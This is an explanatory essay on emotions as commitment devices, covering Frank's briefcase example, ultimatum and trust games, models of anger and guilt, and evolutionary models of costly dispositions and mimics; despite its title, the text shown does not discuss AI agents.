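# Emotions as commitment devices, and whether trained AI agents develop anything like them

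## What is a commitment problem, and how could an emotion solve it?

A person has a commitment problem when he would gain if others believed he will do something that won't be in his interest when the time comes. Many threats and promises create this problem. For example, a landlord threatens to sue over a debt smaller than his lawyer's fee, or a borrower promises to repay a loan that nobody could force him to repay. In the 1980s a few economists, most famously Robert Frank, argued that anger, guilt and some other emotions help people solve such problems. An angry or guilt-prone person carries out threats and promises that a calmer person would abandon. Other people can often tell that he will, so they take his threats seriously and trust his promises before he has to act on them.

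*Passions Within Reason* (Frank, 1988) introduces the commitment problem with a theft. Jones owns a leather briefcase worth $200, and Smith wants it. If Smith takes it, Jones has to decide whether to press charges. Pressing charges gets the briefcase back and sends Smith to jail for 60 days, but the day in court costs Jones $300 in lost earnings. Jones is also about to move to a distant city, so he has no reason to punish Smith to deter future thieves. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he won't believe any threat to go to court, and he can take the briefcase safely.

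### Threats, promises and backward induction

Game theorists reach this conclusion by backward induction, which means working out what the last person to move will do, then using that to work out what the person before him will do. Jones moves last. Compared with his position before the theft, he is down $200 if he lets the matter go and $300 if he goes to court, so he lets it go. Smith moves first and can do the same calculation, so he steals.

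Suppose Smith plans to leave the briefcase alone and Jones plans to prosecute if anyone takes it. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither man can gain by changing his own plan while the other keeps his. Smith would go to jail if he stole the briefcase, and Jones never has to go to court because nobody steals it. But if Smith did steal it, Jones would no longer want to prosecute. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter. It requires that every player would still want to follow his plan at every point the game could reach, including points the players never expect to reach. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium here is for Smith to steal the briefcase and Jones to do nothing.

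The same reasoning applies to extortion. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, modelled a threatener who can carry out a threat only once and cannot commit in advance to doing so. If carrying it out would leave him worse off, he cannot use the threat to extract any money.

Promises fail for the same reason. In the standard example, which Frank takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go, but he fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, and she desperately wants a way to make him believe her. But both of them can see that once she is free she will have no reason to keep her word, so he reluctantly concludes that he has to kill her.

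A statement about one's future conduct raises the problem only if there is a temptation to back out. If Jones stood to gain from going to court, his threat would just predict what he was going to do anyway. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, del Corral (2015) follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in calling this a forecast of one's own behaviour. Del Corral also points out that the stronger the temptation, the more useful a commitment would be, and the less reason anyone has to believe in it.

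Frank uses "rational" to mean "self-interested", though he admits that other writers use it differently. Under a common alternative definition, a person is rational if he picks effective means to whatever he wants, so a man who wants revenge above all else may be rational in ruining himself to get it. When economists in this debate call anger irrational, they mean that it makes the angry person lose money or safety.

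### Three standard games

Most of the experiments on this subject, with people or with machines, use one of three small games. The payoffs below are illustrative.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($5 against $3, or $1 against nothing), so two calculating players end up with $1 each. It doesn't help if only one player is committed to cooperating. If Bob can see that Ann has to cooperate with everybody, he will defect and take the $5. Ann needs a disposition to cooperate only with people who will also cooperate, and some way to identify them.

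The ultimatum game is closer to the briefcase example. One player proposes how to divide $10, in whole dollars, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1, because $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. But if the responder hates low offers so much that she would rather lose the money than accept less than $4, and the proposer knows it, he offers $4. Frank argues more generally that people who are known to dislike unfair deals bargain better because they can credibly threaten to walk away.

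In the trust game, an investor has $10 and can either keep it or give it to a trustee, in which case it grows to $30. The trustee can promise to send back $15 but is free to keep everything. A calculating trustee would keep the $30, so a calculating investor, expecting this, keeps the $10. The investor ends up with $10 and the trustee with nothing, when they could have had $15 each. The trustee's freedom to cheat therefore leaves him $15 worse off and the investor $5 worse off. Yet *Predictable and predictive emotions*, a paper on how trust revives after a breach, notes that strangers in one-shot experiments often come to trust each other, particularly when they can talk.

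### Gaining by losing options

Jones, the kidnapper's victim and the trustee would all be helped by having fewer choices later on. Thomas Schelling made this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He suggested that the victim confess a crime to the kidnapper, or commit one in front of him, so that he has something to reveal if she talks. She will still dislike keeping her promise, but she will now have a reason to keep it.

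*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes a general who burns the bridges behind his own army to show the enemy that it will not retreat. The enemy may then decide to retreat instead. The paper also describes a merchant who gets a loan because he signs a contract under which the law will punish him if he defaults. Another example comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* describes a driver who removes his steering wheel, so that only the other driver can swerve.

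Schelling also imagined a culture in which a promise made with the words "cross my heart" cannot be broken, and everybody knows it. Two people haggle over a house. If only the buyer belongs to this culture, he can say "$16,000, cross my heart" and that is his final offer, while the seller who answers "$19,000" is still bargaining. The buyer wins because he cannot go back on his words. Schelling thought real negotiators look for substitutes for such a promise. Union officials who want $2 and expect management to offer $1.60 may stir up their members until the officials could not accept less than $2 even if they wished to.

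The tactic works only if the other side learns of the commitment in time and the commitment is hard to undo. Both conditions matter for the theory of emotions. In Schelling's example of people who bargain by letter, both may sign binding but incompatible offers before either letter arrives, which makes a sale impossible. If two drivers heading toward each other both throw away their steering wheels, they crash. A general who burns his bridges but keeps boats hidden upriver can still retreat, so he isn't committed to fighting.

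*Credible Threats* (2025), a paper on anger and deterrence, points out that Schelling and the economists who formalised his ideas assumed either that people can commit themselves or that others will believe they can. But few people have the power to commit when they need it. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* objects that few kidnapping victims have anything as bad as kidnapping to confess to. Jones has no practical way to commit himself either. He could sign a contract obliging him to prosecute every petty thief, but nobody does that, and it could deter Smith only if Smith read it first.

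### Emotions in place of contracts

Hirshleifer and Frank proposed that a person's temperament can serve the same purpose as a contract. Hirshleifer circulated his version in 1984 and published an essay on it in 1987, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Frank imagines a man, Jones, who becomes furious when someone steals from him and will give up a day's earnings, or even a week's, to see justice done. If Smith knows this, he leaves Jones's briefcase alone, and Jones keeps his property without going to court.

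Frank describes an emotion as working like a tax on failing to act. A wronged person can decline to retaliate, but he stays outraged, just as a hungry person who declines to eat stays hungry. The emotion makes inaction less attractive but, unlike a burned bridge, doesn't rule out the alternative. If Jones would pay *a* dollars to be rid of the outrage he would feel at Smith getting away with it, letting the matter go now costs him 200 + *a* dollars, while going to court still costs him $300. He prosecutes if *a* is more than 100. If he felt only a mild irritation, worth $50 to be rid of, he still wouldn't prosecute, and a thief who could gauge this would steal as before.

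If Smith fails to notice Jones's temper and steals anyway, Jones loses $300, whereas a calm man would have lost $200. On Frank's figures, the hot-tempered man therefore comes out ahead only if thieves recognise his temper often enough. If thieves recognise it with probability *p* and then keep away, and otherwise steal and are prosecuted, his expected loss is $300(1 − *p*). A calm man, whom everyone robs, loses $200. The temper therefore saves him money if *p* is greater than one third, though this leaves out the unpleasantness of being angry. Whether such a disposition could survive natural selection depends on similar calculations for a whole population.

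Hirshleifer also wrote, in *The Affections and the Passions* (1993), that emotional people must gain materially, not just feel better, to survive in competition with self-interested ones. He distinguished affections, which are stable attitudes of good or ill will towards particular people whatever they do, from passions, which are responses to other people's friendly or unfriendly actions. He argued that either kind of emotion can, within limits, lead a self-interested person to cooperate.

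Frank wrote that Schelling had sketched the theory in a short 1978 paper, that the economist George Akerlof had put it more clearly in 1983, and that Hirshleifer had gone further a year later. In his view, none of them had examined whether and how other people can detect the disposition. Much of his book is about faces, voices and posture because a vengeful temper can only deter people who notice it.

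Fessler and Quintelier, in *Suicide Bombers, Weddings, and Prison Tattoos*, reserve "commitment device" for an action that someone takes on purpose to make himself stick to a course. They find it confusing to apply the term to emotions, because doing so seems to split a person into a strategist and an emotional self that the strategist uses. Their objection fits Jones, who did not choose to be irascible in order to protect his luggage. But the argument requires only that he has the disposition, that it makes him carry out the threat, and that Smith can tell he has it. It is therefore more useful here to define a commitment device broadly, as anything that makes an agent carry out a threat or promise it would otherwise abandon.

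Fessler and Quintelier also distinguish objective commitment, where the penalties for backing out come from the outside world, as with a contract, from subjective commitment, where they come from within, mainly as bad feelings. They argue that signals of objective commitment are more reliable. This seems right, since people can inspect a contract but not someone else's grievance.

### Commitment to others and self-control

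People also bind themselves to guard against their own later choices, not to influence anyone else's. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Someone who puts his savings into a retirement account with heavy penalties for early withdrawal does much the same.

Strategic commitment differs from self-control in that other people must know about it. It works by changing what they expect, so a threat to prosecute does nothing for Jones if Smith never hears of it. The retirement account is a form of self-control and works just as well in secret, because its purpose is to change what its owner will do.

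A single emotion can serve both self-control and strategic commitment, which is why discussions of Frank often fail to separate the two. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises his argument that guilt and anger matter most in people who give too much weight to the present. Someone may know that honesty will pay in the long run and still want the money now. The prospect of immediate guilt offsets that temptation and so helps him control himself. His guilt becomes a strategic commitment only if somebody else sees that he is prone to it and trusts him because of it.

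### Four marks of a commitment-like state

If emotions can solve commitment problems, what exactly about them does the work? Four features recur in the arguments above, and a state that has all of them can count as commitment-like, whether or not it feels like anything:

1. Another's conduct sets it off. Jones is angry because Smith stole from him. A man who is foul-tempered every Monday gives Smith no reason to behave well.
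2. It binds against present interest. The state has to keep the agent on a course when leaving it would pay, as going to court costs Jones $100 more than staying at home.
3. It lasts. A flash of rage that has passed by the day of the hearing would not get Jones to the courthouse.
4. Others can detect it, at least some of the time and before they act.

The list is this reference's summary of the theory; neither Frank nor Hirshleifer sets it out in this form. It fits anger and vengefulness best. It fits love less well, because a steady affection in Hirshleifer's sense is not triggered by something the other person does.

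Critics most doubt the claim that people can detect each other's real emotional dispositions. Frank's favourite illustration is a political rally at Berkeley, where a large Irish setter wandered through an excited crowd and urinated on the back of a young man who was sitting drugged and blank-faced on the steps. The man did not move. Frank's reading is that even a dog could pick out the one person there who would not retaliate. The story is very weak evidence, since nobody counted the cases in which dogs guessed wrong. Collins admires the book but doubts that emotions are hard to fake, and he points out that many psychopaths appear trustworthy. Frank himself expected some mimics to succeed. He thought that if nobody cheated, nobody would keep watch, and cheating would then be likely to succeed.

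## Which problems do anger, vengefulness, guilt and love solve?

Anger and vengefulness make threats credible, while guilt and love make promises credible. Anger counters the temptation to take a bad deal, vengefulness the temptation to let an old injury go, guilt the temptation to break a promise, and love the temptation to leave a partner for a better one. The calculations below assume that other people can see which emotions someone is prone to.

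### Anger

In the ultimatum game, the responder is tempted to accept any offer above zero. A responder known to reject anything below $4 gets $4 of the $10, while a calm one gets $1, so her temper earns her an extra $3 without her having to reject an offer. Rejecting one would be costly punishment, which means harming a wrongdoer at a cost to oneself.

The simplest way to model anger in a game is to give the angry person satisfaction from getting even. *Emotions*, a chapter of teaching notes on behavioural economics, uses the example of a company that earns 2 from bad service and 1 from good service. A badly served customer gets 1 if he keeps quiet and −1 if he complains, so he keeps quiet, and the company serves him badly. If complaining also gives him satisfaction worth 3, his payoff from complaining rises to 2, so he complains. A company that knows this serves him well.

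In this example the satisfaction is a fixed amount, but someone who expected terrible service may not be angry when he gets it. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith (2019), in *Frustration, aggression, and anger in leader-follower games*, make anger depend on what a person expected. They define frustration as

frustration = what the person expected at the start − the most she can still get,

or zero if the difference is negative. In the simplest version of their model, she then chooses whatever gives her the highest value of

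her own payoff − θ × frustration × the other player's payoff,

where θ measures how prone to anger she is. The more frustrated she is, the more she minds the other player doing well.

Suppose the responder expected $4 and the proposer offers less. Rejecting leaves both of them with nothing, which is worth zero to her, so she rejects whenever accepting is worth less than zero.

| Offer | Frustration | Proposer keeps | Value of accepting | She rejects if θ is above |
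|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 1 | $7 | 3 − 7θ | 0.43 |
| $2 | 2 | $8 | 2 − 16θ | 0.13 |
| $1 | 3 | $9 | 1 − 27θ | 0.04 |

She needs a θ above about 0.43 to hold out for $4. A milder woman with a θ of 0.2 would accept $3, so a proposer who knew this would offer that. But once she expects only $3, an offer of $2 frustrates her less, and she accepts it. She ends up with $2, because an offer of $1 would still make her angry enough to refuse even if she expected only $2.

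If she expects $1 from the start, an offer of $1 doesn't frustrate her, and she accepts it however hot-tempered she is. Battigalli and colleagues show that the outcome calm players would reach always remains an equilibrium in games like this one. A bad temper therefore helps only someone who also expects decent treatment.

They also prove that when one player moves and a second responds, an anger-prone responder never ends up with less money in equilibrium than a calm one, provided the first player knows the responder's temper. This can fail with two responders. In one of their examples, the first player avoids one responder's anger by switching to an option that raises that responder's payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers the other's from 3 to 2.

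Whether anger deters also depends on whom the angry person blames. A handyman who hits his thumb with a hammer and takes it out on his apprentice deters nobody, because the apprentice could not have prevented the accident. A person who blames only those whose actions left her worse off avoids this mistake. But in the model, blaming people only for what they intended removes the deterrent. If the responder is certain that the proposer meant to offer $4, she treats an offer of $1 as a slip and accepts it. The proposer can then offer $1 on purpose. This result depends on her never changing her mind about what he intended, an assumption that Battigalli and colleagues find questionable.

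### Vengefulness

Revenge usually comes after the loss and repairs nothing, whereas rejecting a low offer at least stops the proposer from keeping the money. Suppose Smith steals Jones's $200 briefcase and drops it in a river. Going to court would still cost Jones $300, but it can't get the briefcase back. He loses $200 if he lets the matter go and $500 if he prosecutes, so he will prosecute only if he would pay more than $300 to be rid of his outrage. When he could recover the briefcase, that threshold was $100. Being this vengeful can benefit Jones only by preventing thefts.

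Jones's desire for revenge has to last until he can act on it. Suppose revenge is worth $800 to him on the day of the theft, and that value halves every month. He would still go to court after one month, when it is worth $400, but not after two, when it is worth $200. If the hearing is three months away, Smith can steal the briefcase and wait for Jones to calm down. To deter Smith, Jones needs a grudge, meaning a lasting readiness to treat a particular person worse because of what that person did.

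A grudge should end once the wrongdoer has been punished enough, but the two sides may disagree about when that is. Suppose a man from one family injures a man from another, and the second family injures him in return. If both families consider the matter settled, the violence ends. If the first family considers the retaliation a new injury, it will want revenge too, and a feud begins.

A feud can escalate even when both families only want to get even. Suppose each family feels one and a half times the harm its attackers think they did. The first family does what it considers 10 units of harm. The second family feels 15 and returns 15, which the first feels as 22.5. By the fifth attack, the attackers are doing about 50 units of harm by their own count, and they still think they are only repaying what they suffered.

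Hostility can also sustain itself without an original injury, as Battigalli and colleagues describe in models of reciprocity, where people return kindness for kindness and harm for harm. A proposer may make a greedy offer even though she is sure the responder will reject it, because she sees his plan to reject it as unkind and wants to hurt him for it. Each correctly expects the other to be hostile, and both get nothing.

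Their own model of anger rules this out, because nothing has yet disappointed the person who moves first. That makes sense for a single offer, but in a long feud both sides already have grievances. Schnakenberg and Wayne, in *Anger and Political Conflict Dynamics*, model conflict between groups that lack full information and have both psychological and strategic motives. They think the interaction between the two kinds of motive is poorly understood.

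### Guilt

Anger doesn't help in the trust game, at least in the model of Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Smith. The investor has no move after the trustee's decision, so she can't punish him for keeping the money. He will repay her only if something makes him want to.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, which they published the following year, propose that guilt depends on how far one person lets another down. The let-down is the amount by which someone's payoff falls short of what she expected before play began, and a player feels guilty only about the part he could have prevented. What they call simple guilt gives him a utility of

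his own payoff − *g* × the amount by which he lets the other player down,

where *g* is his sensitivity to guilt.

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg used a trust game in *Promises and Partnership* (2006). If the truster stays out, both players get $5. If she trusts the other player, he can keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives her $12 five times out of six. Keeping the $14 gains him $4 and costs her $10 on average.

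Suppose she thought there was a 0.8 chance that he would roll. She then expected $8, so a betrayal lets her down by $8. He gets 14 − 8*g* from betraying her and 10 from keeping his promise, so he keeps it if *g* is above 0.5. This calculation treats the die roll as a certain $10. The exact formula raises the threshold to 0.6, because one time in six she would have got nothing anyway and he doesn't feel guilty about that.

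If she had put the chance at only 0.4, a betrayal would let her down by $4, and he would need a *g* above 1 to resist the temptation. So a promise can matter even though nobody can enforce it, because if she believes it, she expects more, and he would feel worse about breaking it.

If she cares only about money, her decision to trust him also shows that she expects at least $5 from him, because she gave up a certain $5 to do it. He can therefore infer that a betrayal would let her down by at least $5. If his *g* is above 0.8, that is enough to make him repay her, whatever she thought the exact odds were.

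In these models, a person's anger depends on what she expected, while her guilt depends on what someone else expected of her. A trustee therefore feels less guilt when he cheats someone who expected little, so other people's guilt may give the least protection to people who have been cheated many times. A trustee's guilt disappears if he repays the person who trusted him, or if she releases him from his promise and stops expecting the money.

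Battigalli and Dufwenberg distinguish simple guilt, where a person dislikes letting others down, from guilt from blame, where he dislikes others believing that he meant to. In their example, Ann and Bob each have a chance to steal Cleo's $2. Suppose Bob is honest and Ann's sensitivity to guilt is 1.5. With simple guilt, taking the $2 would make Ann feel as bad as losing $3, so she doesn't steal. With guilt from blame, she would feel only as bad as losing $1.50 if Cleo can't tell who took the money and suspects both equally, so she steals. Simple guilt is therefore the better commitment device when a betrayal would be hard to trace.

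Guilt can also make someone too cautious on another person's behalf. In another of their examples, Ann chooses between a safe $5 for Bob and a gamble that gives him $0 or $12 with equal chances. If Bob expects Ann to take the gamble, he expects $6. The gamble would leave him $6 short of that half the time, an average letdown of $3, while the safe option would always leave him $1 short. A guilt-prone Ann therefore chooses the safe option, although it gives him $1 less on average.

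### Love

Living with someone usually means giving something up. Suppose Ann would have to leave a job worth 30 to her if she moved in with Bob. A lasting relationship would be worth 50 to her, and one that soon ended would be worth nothing. She should move only if Bob is more than 60% likely to stay.

Bob wants Ann to move in with him, but he might later meet someone he likes better. If there is a 70% chance of that and he would always leave for that person, Ann turns him down and both lose the relationship. If he loves her enough that the chance of his leaving is only 20%, she moves in.

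Frank compares this problem to renting a flat. Landlords and tenants can't search the whole market, so each settles for a good match. Later, the landlord may find someone who will pay more, or the tenant may find somewhere cheaper. If either could end the arrangement as soon as that happened, neither could rely on it. A lease solves this by making it expensive to leave. *The function of love* (Gelbart, Walter and colleagues, 2025) explains his argument that love does the same for couples by making them less inclined to pursue anyone else.

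Frank's example is a wife who married her husband because he was the best match she could get. If the actor Tom Selleck bought the house next door and announced that he was available, she would leave. If she had married for love, she might well stay. A commitment based on calculation alone is insecure because someone with more of the qualities that made you the best choice would be a better choice. *Crazy Love* concludes that you should not accept a partner who wanted you for rational reasons in the first place. A more desirable rival shouldn't end an attachment that your objective desirability didn't cause.

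The same problem arises when a partner becomes less desirable. Prospect describes a female animal whose mate is wounded and who would do better to find another male to help rear her brood. It argues that human emotions prevent such desertion and so keep marriages together in bad times.

Frank (2013) wrote in *In the Quest for Love, Costs vs. Benefits* that people often reject otherwise attractive suitors who have poor earnings prospects. He also thought that emotions often lead people to better relationships than narrow economic considerations would. Both claims can be true if calculation affects whom people fall in love with and love then makes them less willing to leave.

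Gelbart and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which love leads people to display their commitment so openly that potential rivals stop pursuing them. They cite Liu Yuchen, who proposed publicly at the 2024 Olympics with a ring from a company that sells each customer only one engagement ring in a lifetime. Even if his feelings later changed, he would find it harder to convince another woman that he was serious, so the display works more by limiting his options than by reducing temptation.

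They prefer this account partly because people in their studies reported less love when they had better alternatives, which suggests that love weakens when a couple most needs it. That is a serious problem for the idea that love shuts out temptation altogether, but Bob's love can still help Ann if it makes him sufficiently less likely to leave.

Love also needs a limit, because if Ann would stay however badly Bob treated her, he would have less reason to treat her well. To work as a commitment device without inviting exploitation, love has to last when a better partner appears but end under some kinds of mistreatment.

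### When threats fail

A threat works only if it comes with a promise, usually unstated, not to punish the other side if it complies. If an angry responder would reject every offer, the proposer gets nothing whether he offers $1 or $4, so he has no reason to offer more. Battigalli and colleagues build this condition into their definition of a threat, in which the responder punishes the selfish choice but does what pays her best if the first player complies. In their model, anger meets the condition without deliberate restraint, because a responder who gets an offer as good as she expected is not frustrated.

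*Grammar of Anger* (2017) describes a theory that anger evolved as a way to bargain for better treatment. An angry person can threaten harm or make his cooperation conditional on how others treat him. Neither tactic makes sense if he stays just as hostile after they give him what he wants.

Richard Nixon's "madman theory" was that the North Vietnamese should hear that "we can't restrain him when he's angry" and that he had his hand on the nuclear button, according to a remark quoted in *Emotions*. A leader who can't control himself may make an otherwise absurd threat believable. But if nobody can restrain him, his enemies have less reason to think he will stop once they give in.

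Threats can also fail because both sides are committed. Suppose two people are dividing $10 and each would be too angry to accept less than $6. Each can see that the other means it, but they still get nothing, because no division gives both of them $6. If only one of them had this temper, that person could have taken $6 and left the other $4.

A moderate temper is less dangerous. On Frank's view, an emotion is like a tax, so a person can still give in if the alternative is bad enough. Suppose each of the two bargainers would pay $3 to avoid the outrage of accepting an even split. Taking $5 still leaves each the equivalent of $2 better off than no deal, so they can settle. If each would pay $7 to avoid the outrage, they would both walk away.

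Two people committed to keeping promises don't block each other in this way. In the trust game, a guilt-prone investor and a guilt-prone trustee can still make the exchange, and they could later swap roles and repeat it.

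## How can a costly disposition survive selection?

An angry responder who turns down $1 goes home with less money than a calm one who takes it. If more money means more food and more surviving children, selection should have eliminated tempers like hers. Frank and Hirshleifer answered that her temper also changes what people offer her. Whether she ends up with more than the calm responder depends on how often proposers can see her temper and how many other people share it.

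Economists study this with a method that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992 and that Güth and Hartmut Kliemt later named the indirect evolutionary approach. Instead of inheriting a fixed behaviour, individuals in these models inherit preferences. The model then runs in a loop:

1. Each individual inherits some preferences, such as a hatred of low offers.
2. Individuals meet and do whatever best satisfies those preferences, given what they know about each other.
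3. The modeller counts the material payoff that each of them gets and ignores how satisfied anyone feels.
4. Types with higher material payoffs make up more of the next generation.

The third step makes this a hard test for revenge to pass. The badly served customer's satisfaction from complaining would matter here only through what it makes him do. A taste for revenge can spread only if people who have it gain more from how others react to it than they lose by taking revenge.

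In Güth and Yaari's game, players knew each other's preferences, and a preference for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that when nearly everybody has it, a rare individual without it does worse. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied the method to people who return harm after the damage is done, as Jones would if his briefcase were already in the river. He argued that such people can reproduce more successfully.

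### Angry and calm responders

Suppose some responders in the $10 ultimatum game are angry types, who reject anything below $4, and the rest are calm types, who accept $1. Proposers care only about money. Before making an offer, a proposer can tell which type he is facing with probability *p*, and otherwise he has no information about that responder's type. So *p* measures the observability of a responder's disposition.

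A proposer who can tell the two types apart offers $4 to an angry type and $1 to a calm one. If he can't, his best offer depends on the angry types' share of the population, *a*. If he offers $4, everyone accepts and he keeps $6. If he offers $1, only the calm types accept, so he makes 9(1 − *a*) dollars on average. Offering $4 is better once *a* is more than one third.

| Share of angry types | An angry responder earns | A calm responder earns |
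|---|---|---|
| Below one third | 4*p* | 1 |
| Above one third | 4 | 4 − 3*p* |

When angry types are rare, they do better than calm types only if *p* is above 1/4. Once angry types make up more than a third of the population, proposers who can't tell a responder's type offer $4, so calm types benefit too. But proposers still recognise some calm types and offer them $1, so angry types do better whenever *p* is above zero.

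If *p* is between zero and 1/4, the outcome depends on where the population starts. Suppose *p* is 0.1. A rare angry type earns $0.40 against a calm type's $1 and dies out. If 40% of people started out angry, angry types would earn $4 against calm types' $3.70 and take over. A small, isolated group might end up with more than one-third angry types by luck, but a large population probably wouldn't.

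The model takes the $4 demand as given, but a higher demand could do better. Suppose everyone rejects offers below $4, and someone appears who rejects anything below $9. Proposers who can read him offer $9, since keeping $1 is better than nothing, and the others offer $4, which he refuses. If a proposer can read him with probability *p*, he earns 9*p* on average, which beats $4 when *p* is above 4/9. If *p* were that high, ever higher demands would spread. Letting proposers choose their responders could stop this, because they would avoid him. Choice of partner also helps guilt-prone trustees, because investors would look for them.

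### When nobody can see the difference

When *p* is zero and angry types make up less than a third of the population, proposers offer $1. Angry types reject it and earn nothing, while calm types accept it, so anger disappears. Above a third, proposers offer everyone $4, nobody rejects it, and both types earn the same. Selection then does nothing to maintain the share of angry types. If that share drifts below a third, proposers switch to offering $1 and the angry types die out.

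Occasional mistakes make this more likely. Suppose one offer in twenty is $1 by accident, whoever the responder is. Above the one-third mark, angry types then average $3.80 and calm types $3.85, because the calm ones take the dollar. This small gap always favours the calm types. A little observability would reverse it, since with this many mistakes angry types do better once *p* is above about 0.018.

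Ely and Yilankaya (1997) proved a general version of this in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*. If selection depends only on the fitness of the actions people choose, then once a population has settled down, its overall pattern of play must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. When nobody can see my preferences, they can change only my own action, not how you treat me. If that action earns less than another would, somebody with different preferences will take the better action and have more descendants.

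A population in which proposers offer $4 and responders would reject less passes this test, because no responder has to reject an offer. But Ely and Yilankaya also showed that, under weak extra assumptions, play must be a perfect equilibrium, roughly one that survives small mistakes. This population fails that stricter test for the reason the five-cent gap illustrates.

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya compared hidden preferences with visible ones, and with cases in between. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must again be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, so mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can't be stable. If they are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, which here means that no other strategy would give a higher average material payoff if everyone played it. This rules out mutual defection.

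Mutants can invade an inefficient population if they can recognise each other. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes mutants who behave like everyone else when they meet ordinary members but play efficiently with each other. They lose nothing in most encounters and gain in the rest, so they spread.

This result supports the case for guilt more than the case for anger. Any accepted offer in the ultimatum game distributes the full $10, so efficiency rules out rejections but doesn't determine whether the responder gets $1 or $4.

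### Could random variation explain rejections instead?

Some models are meant to explain why people reject low offers without assuming that others can tell who has a temper. They rely on the fact that some mistakes lose less money than others. When two people are splitting $10, a responder who turns down $1 loses only that $1, but a proposer whose $1 offer is rejected by someone who would have accepted $2 loses the $8 he could have kept. If mutation keeps producing a few responders who reject low offers, they die out slowly because they lose so little, and in the meantime proposers do better by offering more.

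In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) re-examined a well-known simulation of this kind by Rand and colleagues. In the simulation, 100 individuals played one another in both roles, and those who earned more were more likely to reproduce. Each mutant's offer and minimum demand were drawn at random from between nothing and the whole sum. Mutants therefore offered and demanded half on average, so mutation pushed the population towards fair offers regardless of selection. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let each mutation change an offer or demand by at most a tenth of the sum, offers and demands stayed lower unless selection was also weakened.

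In these models, average offers and demands end up at half the sum when there is no selection, because that is the middle of the range. A modeller can therefore match any average between zero and half the sum by adjusting the strength of selection.

The models also predict that responders who would accept anything should be the most common, and that responders should become steadily rarer as their minimum demand rises. Akdeniz and van Veelen report that laboratory data do not show this pattern, and they conclude that a successful model needs some way for rejecting offers to benefit the responder. A 2000 model by Nowak and colleagues provides one by letting proposers find out how little a particular responder will accept, which makes *p*, as used above, greater than zero.

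### Why small distortions can pay

The 1/4 threshold for anger is high partly because the model allows only two tempers that are far apart. If preferences can vary by small steps, much less observability may be enough. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2003) showed that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of distortion benefits the player because of how opponents respond. If types with higher material payoffs become more common, then, evolution won't eliminate such distortions. The paper also showed that preferences that match material payoffs exactly need not take over, even when others see preferences imperfectly.

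Their explanation, also given in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, is that a small bias causes a negligible direct loss but can bring a sizeable indirect gain. Suppose two fishermen sell at the same market, where the price per tonne is $12,000 minus $1,000 for every tonne they land between them. If both care only about money, each lands 4 tonnes and earns $16,000.

Suppose one of them loves fishing so much that each tonne feels worth $600 more to him than its price. If his rival doesn't know this and still lands 4 tonnes, the enthusiast lands 4.3 and earns $15,910, a loss of only $90. If the rival does know, he expects a bigger catch and a lower price, so he cuts back to 3.8 tonnes. The enthusiast then lands 4.4 and earns $16,720, a gain of $720.

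A bias of *b* thousand dollars per tonne costs *b*²/4 thousand dollars when the rival doesn't notice it and brings in 4*b*/3 − 2*b*²/9 thousand when he does. For a small bias, *b*² is much smaller than *b*, so the gain is far larger than the cost. If the rival notices only one time in ten, and the enthusiast knows when the rival has noticed, a bias of $600 per tonne loses about $9 on average, but a bias of $300 gains about $18.

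This argument applies to an exaggerated love of fishing as well as to anger, and the bias that selection favours can leave everyone worse off. If both fishermen can see each other's biases, and the more profitable bias keeps spreading, each ends up overvaluing a tonne of fish by $2,400. Each then lands 4.8 tonnes and earns $11,520, compared with $16,000 when neither was biased.

That outcome is inefficient, but it doesn't contradict the result for visible preferences, because Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allow any preferences, while the fishermen's can vary only in how much they overvalue a catch. If mutants could recognise each other and land only 3 tonnes apiece when they met, they would earn $18,000 each. They could behave like everyone else the rest of the time, so they would spread.

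### Cooperators and mimics

In the models above, a proposer may fail to detect a responder's disposition, but he never mistakes it for a different one. Frank's 1988 model allows for mimics, agents that show the signs of a disposition without having it. Cooperators keep their side of a bargain, while defectors cheat and may pass themselves off as cooperators. Two cooperators get 4 each, and two defectors get 2 each. When a defector cheats a cooperator, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Let *h* be the share of cooperators.

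If everyone could spot a defector, cooperators would deal only with each other and earn 4. Defectors could then deal only with each other, so they would earn 2 and die out.

If defectors could mimic cooperators perfectly, people would pair up at random. On average, a cooperator would earn 4*h* and a defector would earn 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), or 4*h* + 2. Defectors would always earn 2 more, so cooperators would die out, and then everyone would earn only 2.

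Frank's third case lies between these. A cooperator can give up 1 unit of payoff to examine potential partners closely enough to find another cooperator, which leaves her with 3. If she doesn't examine them, her expected payoff is 4*h*. She is indifferent when 4*h* = 3, or when 75% of people are cooperators.

If only 60% of the population are cooperators, a cooperator would average 2.4 by taking a chance on a partner and gets 3 by scrutinizing partners first, so she scrutinizes them. The mimics then have to deal with each other and get 2, so cooperators become more common. If 80% are cooperators, taking a chance gives a cooperator an average of 3.2, so nobody bothers with scrutiny. Mimics then average 5.2 and become more common. The population settles at 75% cooperators.

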